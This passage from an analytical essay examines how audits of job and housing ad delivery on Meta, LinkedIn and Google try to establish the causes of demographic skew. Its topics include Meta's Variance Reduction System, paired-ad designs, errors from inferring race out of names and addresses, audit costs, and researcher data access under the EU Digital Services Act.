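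In that case the correction may have cost Meta little immediate revenue, because an advertiser with a budget of $20 spends about $20 either way. Meta could still lose revenue later if housing advertisers notice that their money reaches fewer people and spend it elsewhere. Meta has published nothing on either effect, so it is unclear how strong a financial reason it has to leave skew alone, which is the part of the argument that matters most to its critics. Imana and colleagues recommend that Meta share the cost with advertisers. A rule requiring this would at least reveal how large the cost is.

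### Why a successful correction does not identify the cause

VRS compares who saw an ad with who could have seen it, and adjusts bids until the two are closer. It would do the same whatever caused the difference.

In the invented auctions, when the woman misses the job ad because of a low predicted click rate, a multiplier of 1.2 reverses the result, whether the prediction comes from a stereotype or from a real difference in interest. The same multiplier also works when the platform predicts the same click rate for her as for the man but a cosmetics company has raised the best rival score to 14 cents. The job ad is worth 12 cents plus a quality score of one cent, so the multiplier raises its total from 13 cents to 12 × 1.2 + 1 = 15.4 cents, and she sees it.

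The variance figures don't help either, because they don't show which way an ad skewed. An ad that reaches too many Black users and one that reaches too many white users can have the same variance. Imana and colleagues expected their hair and golf ads to skew in opposite directions without VRS, but the variances don't show whether they did. If they did, the platform's predictions are the most likely cause. If all six ads skewed the same way, a shared factor, such as cheaper competition for one group, would be a better explanation. Regional differences could also contribute, since the researchers inferred race from region and, to save money, did not repeat the tests with the regions reversed.

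The settlement shows that two parties can agree on a correction without agreeing on a cause. The Justice Department alleged that Meta's algorithms relied on traits such as race and sex. When Meta (2023) announced VRS, it said instead that people's "interests or activity" could affect who sees an ad. Because the case settled, no court had to decide which explanation was right.

Meta's own records could help to show why ordinary delivery passes some people over for housing ads. VRS shows the ads to those people, which can expose false predictions. If they click more often than the models predicted, the predictions were too low. If they click as rarely as predicted, the predictions were accurate, though the low interest could still reflect past exclusion. If the models had predicted equal interest all along, the most likely reason the ads had not reached them is that rival advertisers bid more.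 Meta has been able to collect this evidence since it introduced VRS, but it does not appear to have published any.

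## What audits can and cannot establish about the cause

Outsiders cannot see Meta's records, so they have to infer the cause of skew from the audiences that ads reach. Good experiments can rule out several explanations, but they cannot show that a platform learned the skew from biased data or that its pursuit of revenue caused the skew, which are the claims that matter most to critics.

The table lists the claims an audit might make, from weakest to strongest.

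| Claim | Design that supports it | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| The audience is skewed | Compare the ad's audience with a baseline | The baseline fits, and the group labels are accurate |
| The advertiser's targeting did not cause it | Target a balanced list of people | No other setting favours one group |
| Competition did not cause it | Run paired ads and look for skew in opposite directions | Both ads face the same rivals |
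| Early clicks on the ad did not cause it | Track the audience from the start, or use images people cannot see | People could not tell the ads apart |
| Qualifications do not explain it | Pair similar jobs at employers with different workforces | The two jobs have the same requirements |
| Biased training data caused it | None from outside; retrain the model on corrected data | The correction leaves real preferences intact |
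| The revenue objective caused it | None from outside; change how the platform ranks ads and keep its predictions fixed | There is a clear alternative objective |

The table omits users' actual interest in the job because outsiders have no good way to rule it out as a cause. An audit can rule out targeting, competition, early clicks and qualifications, but the platform may still have correctly predicted who wanted the job.

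Comparing paired ads may not fully rule out competition between advertisers as a cause, although Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2024), in *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes*, describe it as the only known way to separate the platform's algorithm from market effects. If a platform rates one ad above its partner for men and women alike, that ad can still win more of the expensive auctions for women. This is unlikely to explain all the results of the 2021 job audit, because the ads for Instacart, Netflix and the jeweller would all need the same advantage over their partners. An auditor could check for this effect by running each ad at several budgets.

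### One result with several possible causes

Datta, Tschantz and Datta (2014) encountered this problem early, in *Automated Experiments on Ad Privacy Settings*. Their program simulated people browsing the web and used Google's Ad Settings page to set some users' gender to female and others' to male. All of the simulated users then visited the same employment websites, and the program recorded the ads they saw. Google showed the simulated men more ads from a career coaching agency that promised large salaries.

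In the experiment, the gender setting almost certainly caused the difference, because the program assigned the simulated users to groups at random and compared only users that ran at the same time. The simulated women and men also had the same browsing history, and no personal preferences that could explain the difference.

Several explanations fit the result. The agency may have aimed its ads at men, or other advertisers may have outbid it for women. Google's software may also have predicted that women were less likely to click, based either on a stereotype or on how women had actually responded before. Datta and colleagues write that they cannot tell whether Google, advertisers, websites or users were responsible.

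Later auditors controlled the targeting by buying the ads themselves, and they ran the ads in pairs to account for competition from other advertisers. Neither step helps distinguish a stereotype from an accurate prediction.

### Why biased and accurate predictions can look the same

Consider again the invented job ad whose audience is 62.5% male because the platform predicts that 2.0% of men and 1.6% of women will click. The platform could have arrived at 1.6% in different ways:

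| Where the 1.6% came from | Women who would really click | Men among viewers |
|---|---|---|
| Records from years when few women saw such ads, which led the model to underestimate women | 2.0% | 62.5% |
| An accurate measure of women's interest, which past exclusion did not affect | 1.6% | 62.5% |
| An accurate measure of women's interest, which past exclusion had lowered | 1.6% | 62.5% |

The advertiser sees the same audience whatever the cause. Facebook reports clicks by gender, and if the system underestimated women's interest, women who saw the ad would click as often as men. But an auditor would need to show the ad about 17,000 times to each sex for a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference between click rates of 1.6% and 2.0%. The bigger problem is that real platforms predict each person's interest separately, so similar click rates among viewers would not prove that men and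 women in general are equally interested.

Researchers could choose the source list for Facebook's audience-building tool, but nobody outside Meta can choose the training data for the models that predict clicks.

The revenue objective is equally hard to isolate. A platform that aimed only to create value for advertisers would also rank ads by bid times predicted clicks and send the job ad to the same people. So the claim that the revenue objective caused the skew means little without specifying what the platform would do instead. In the example, men make up 62.5% of viewers if each spot goes to the most valuable ad, 55.6% if the platform shows the ad in proportion to its predictions, and 50% if it picks viewers at random.

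In their 2021 audit, Imana and colleagues attribute the differences between their paired ads to factors unrelated to qualifications, "such as revenue or engagement goals of the platform". Their design supports the claim that qualifications don't explain the differences, but their suggestion about the platform's goals is a reasonable guess.

### People whose group is unknown

Auditors also have to know who saw an ad, and their data on this are often the worst. In the LinkedIn half of the 2021 audit, the researchers inferred viewers' gender from their counties, which LinkedIn often withheld. For one audience, they could not classify 332 of the 806 showings of the Domino's ad or 331 of the 757 showings of the Instacart ad. Among the rest, the share of women was 5.3 percentage points higher for the Instacart ad. If women made up 55% of the unclassified viewers for Domino's and 45% for Instacart,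 the true share would be about one point higher for the Domino's ad.

Imana and colleagues disregard the missing viewers, assuming that men and women are spread evenly across counties. But because LinkedIn hides only counties with one or two viewers, a group that rarely sees the ad is more likely to disappear from the figures. If an ad reached three men in each of ten counties and two women in each of ten others, women would make up 40% of its audience, but the report would list 30 men and no women. This rule tends to exaggerate skew, so LinkedIn's real gaps may have been even smaller than the measured ones.

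In the 2019 Facebook experiments, about 10% of delivery fell outside the areas that the researchers had mapped to a race. This share is too small to overturn the main finding about race. The audience was 72% white for the lumber ads and at most 25% white for the janitor ads. Even if every unclassified viewer of the lumber ads were Black and every unclassified viewer of the janitor ads were white, the white shares would still be about 65% and 33%.

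For their Google campaigns, Corpus and Koenecke simulated the gender of users whose gender was unknown. They recalculated the skew 1,000 times under each of several assumptions, including one based on a marketing firm's estimate that 58% of these users are male. Under most of the assumptions, their split-budget campaigns still came closer to an equal audience than the original campaign did. This makes the comparison more credible, but the simulations cover only assumptions that the researchers thought reasonable, and people whom Google cannot classify may be unusual in ways that nobody has measured.

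### Guessing race from names

Only a few US states publish voter records that include race. Elsewhere, auditors can estimate race from surnames and addresses with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, the method Meta uses for its Variance Reduction System.

In their study of inferred attributes, Imana and colleagues applied the method to 100,000 North Carolina voters whose race they knew. They assigned a race when its estimated probability exceeded 50%, the threshold Meta uses. Of the people the method labelled Black, half were not Black and 47% were white. It did better with white voters, though 14% of the people it labelled white were Black.

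They then simulated an audit with two ads and an audience of 30,000. The simulated platform showed the first ad to Black users 13% less often than normal and to everyone else 13% more often. It showed the second ad to everyone at the same rate.

| | Race known | Race inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Audience the auditor intends | 15,000 Black, 15,000 white | 15,000 Black, 15,000 white |
| Audience the auditor gets | 15,000 Black, 15,000 white | 9,621 Black, 19,460 white |
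| Black share of the first ad's viewers, as measured | 43% | 48% |
| Black share of the second ad's viewers, as measured | 50% | 50% |
| Z score (1.64 needed) | 4.07 | 1.39 |

When an auditor infers users' race, the people labelled Black are a mixture of Black and white users, so the platform appears to treat the two groups more alike than it does. A real skew of seven points can look like two, which is small enough for the auditor to miss.

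The researchers prove that in their model, labelling errors always shrink the measured skew and never create skew where there is none, although they had expected that errors could also exaggerate it. The proof assumes that the platform's decisions depend on people's true race and are unrelated to the labelling errors. That may not hold if the platform responds to neighbourhood. It may then treat a white person in a mostly Black area like that person's neighbours, and the method is also likely to mislabel that person. The measured skew could then exceed the real skew. The researchers leave this case to future work, and they cite a study of Uber users in which inferred race sometimes understated and sometimes overstated disparities.

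They also propose a correction. An auditor who knows the method's error rates can solve two equations for the platform's delivery rate and its skew, then estimate how many Black and white people saw each ad. With a simulated audience of 10,000, the corrected test detected skews that the uncorrected test missed, in which Black users saw the first ad between 8% and 26% less often than normal.

The correction looks more useful for estimating the size of a skew than for proving that one exists. In the example, if the platform treated both ads alike, chance would produce a measured gap at least this large about 8% of the time, even though the corrected counts give a seemingly conclusive Z score of about 3.7. The correction enlarges accidental gaps as well as real ones, and the test does not allow for this. The simulations appear to leave out this random variation, so they would not reveal the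 false alarms. A larger audience and a stricter threshold for labelling people are both safer remedies, although the stricter threshold excludes anyone whose name and address give an unclear answer.

These errors may also affect Meta's compliance with its settlement. An ad's audience could be within the limit by estimated race but further from the target by actual race. The settlement's reviewer saw only totals, so could not have noticed this. Imana and colleagues say the question needs separate study because Meta's system doesn't compare pairs of ads.

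### What Meta's own experiments mean for paired ads

Marketing researchers call the same phenomenon divergent delivery. When they run two ads against each other to learn which message works better, the comparison is unreliable if the platform shows the ads to different kinds of people.

Burtch and colleagues used data that outsiders do not have to measure whether two versions of an ad campaign reach different people. Meta tells advertisers the age and gender of the people who saw each ad. The researchers could also compare those people's devices, numbers of friends and recent logins, along with a 72-number embedding that Meta uses to rank ads. They found that the two audiences often differed. This supports the premise of paired audits because the finding comes from ordinary campaigns rather than a few ads designed to provoke skew.

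Auditors may also need to control ad settings more strictly. By default, Meta may decide whether an ad appears on Facebook or Instagram, which have different users. If Meta placed one ad in a pair on Instagram more often, that ad could reach younger people for that reason alone. The platform would still have caused the difference, but it would be poor evidence of a stereotype about the job. Burtch and colleagues think automatic placement probably contributed to uneven audiences in an earlier marketing experiment. They recommend choosing the placement by hand and keeping the budget, bidding, schedule and target audience identical.

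Two ads that reach equal numbers of men and women may still reach different kinds of people, so an audit that finds no gender skew may have missed other differences in delivery. Among campaigns that sought awareness, hidden differences began to appear once the test statistic for age or gender passed 1.5, which is below the usual threshold for significance.

Meta's tests make each user eligible for only one version of an ad, while the two ads in a paired audit usually target the same people and can compete for the same spot. If the Domino's ad narrowly beats the Instacart ad for a group of men, it takes spots that the Instacart ad might otherwise have won, which makes the two audiences more different. This effect is probably small, because the skews in the 2019 experiments were similar with and without competition between the researchers' own ads. An auditor could avoid this competition by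 using Meta's testing tool.

Four of the five people who wrote the divergent delivery study work for Meta, one of them part-time. The study does not include click predictions, so it can show that audiences diverge and under which settings, but not whether the predictions behind the divergence were accurate.

### Cost, sample size and the choice of ads

The 2021 job audit cost nearly $5,000 in ads and took several months, and Imana and colleagues mention a study of political ads that cost up to $13,000. Small gaps are especially expensive to detect. On LinkedIn, $50 bought about 800 showings of a driver ad, and the researchers could classify about 450 of them. An auditor would need about 1,600 classified viewers per ad, at a cost of roughly $170 to $180, to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point gap. Detecting a two-point gap would require almost 10,000 classified viewers and cost more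 than $1,000 per ad, not counting repeats.

Repeating a test makes the result more reliable for that pair of ads but provides little evidence about other jobs. The 2021 audit's nine Facebook tests used only three pairs of employers. The gaps were too large to be accidents, but even if the direction of skew had nothing to do with the employers' workforces, it would match them in all three pairs one time in eight. The ads for the three pairs of colleges in the education audit also skewed in the expected direction, which makes coincidence much less likely.

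Auditors also choose ads they expect to skew. This is sensible when they have little money and want to find out whether a problem exists, but it means the average skew in published audits is probably higher than the average for all job ads. Imana and colleagues wonder whether platforms optimize delivery more heavily for scarce or well-paid jobs, but nobody seems to have tested this.

Test ads also typically run for a day or less, often from an account with little history. A large employer may have advertised for years, giving the platform's models plenty of data about who responds, so its ads could be more or less skewed than an auditor's. To learn how common skew is, researchers would need a random sample of real job ads and the demographics of the people who saw them.

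Imana and colleagues suggest that platforms give auditors a discount on ads, though they worry that ordinary advertisers would pose as auditors to get it. Cheaper ads would let auditors collect larger samples and test more kinds of jobs, but auditors still wouldn't see the platform's predictions.

### Tests that need inside access

The most useful test would show a job ad to a small, random share of users, regardless of the auction's result. In the invented example, showing the ad at random to women about 8,000 times would give Meta a four-in-five chance of detecting that women click 2.0% of the time, rather than the predicted 1.6%. Comparing clicks with predictions, as with the records from Meta's Variance Reduction System, would help separate inaccurate predictions from real differences in interest and from high prices.

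If the prediction turned out to be wrong, engineers could look for the source by training two copies of the model, one on the usual records and one on records weighted so that men and women had seen each kind of job ad equally often. They could then run both copies on the same auctions. A smaller skew from the second copy would suggest that unequal exposure in the past had distorted the first copy.

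If the engineers reweighted the records so that men and women had clicked equally often, they would erase real differences in interest along with false ones, and the skew would shrink whatever its cause. It would be cleaner for them to train the second copy only on responses to randomly shown ads. That copy would have far less data, so they would need to compare it with one trained on an equally small sample of ordinary records.

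A platform could test the effect of the revenue objective by keeping its predictions fixed and changing only how it ranks ads. In the example, the ranking rule alone accounts for the 6.9-point difference between proportional delivery and the usual auction.

The skew requires both unequal predictions and a rule that acts on them, so the remaining 5.6 points cannot be treated as the share caused by the data. If the platform predicted the same click rate for men and women, the usual auction would produce a balanced audience. Choosing viewers at random would also produce one, even if the predictions stayed unequal. Critics who blame the data and critics who blame the revenue objective could therefore both be right.

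Engineers could also remove groups of features from the model one at a time to see which information produces the difference in delivery between men and women. They might, for example, remove stated gender, then the pages a person has liked, then activity on other websites. If removing gender changed little, other features might be standing in for it, as they did in Facebook's audience-building tool. If removing activity on other websites eliminated the skew, that activity could have reflected either a stereotype or a real interest in the job.

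If women are less interested in a job, none of these tests would show why. Finding the reason would require evidence from outside the platform, such as surveys or a comparison of women who grew up with different opportunities.

Meta does not appear to have published any of these tests for job ads. An outsider would need Meta's cooperation to run them. Imana and colleagues point to a proposed framework for cooperative audits, in which a platform gives an auditor special access under rules that protect the auditor's independence.

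### Data access under the Digital Services Act

Under Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act, approved researchers can also request non-public data from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, including Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn and Google Search. The detailed rules took effect on 29 October 2025. Researchers must belong to a research organization, be independent of commercial interests and be able to keep the data secure. Ireland's national regulator decides on each request for data from these companies.

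The research must concern "systemic risks" in the EU. These include discrimination, and the Act requires platforms to consider their systems for selecting ads when they assess such risks. The rules list examples of data researchers may request, including records of what individuals saw and clicked, advertising prices, and the results of a platform's own experiments. If researchers could also obtain the click predictions for job ads, they could check them against the clicks that followed, but only for the people to whom the platform had chosen to show the ads.

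A platform can ask the regulator to amend a request if it doesn't have the data, or if sharing them would endanger security or trade secrets. Meta might well object on these grounds to handing over its predictions. The Act grants access only to data, so researchers could not use it to make a platform retrain a model or show ads at random. It also would not help much with racial skew in the United States.

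The Act separately requires these companies to keep a public archive of ads, with each ad's content, main targeting criteria and the number of people it reached. Meta's archive also breaks down the reach of EU ads by age and gender. Researchers could use it to study skew across thousands of real job ads, which would help with the problem of unrepresentative tests. But it doesn't include the bids or predictions that would explain the skew.

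Researchers with a legal right to data can still have difficulty getting it. In October 2025, the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta had made it too burdensome for researchers to obtain even public data. Researchers have been able to apply for non-public data since late 2025, but as of December 2026, no published audit of ad delivery appears to have used it.
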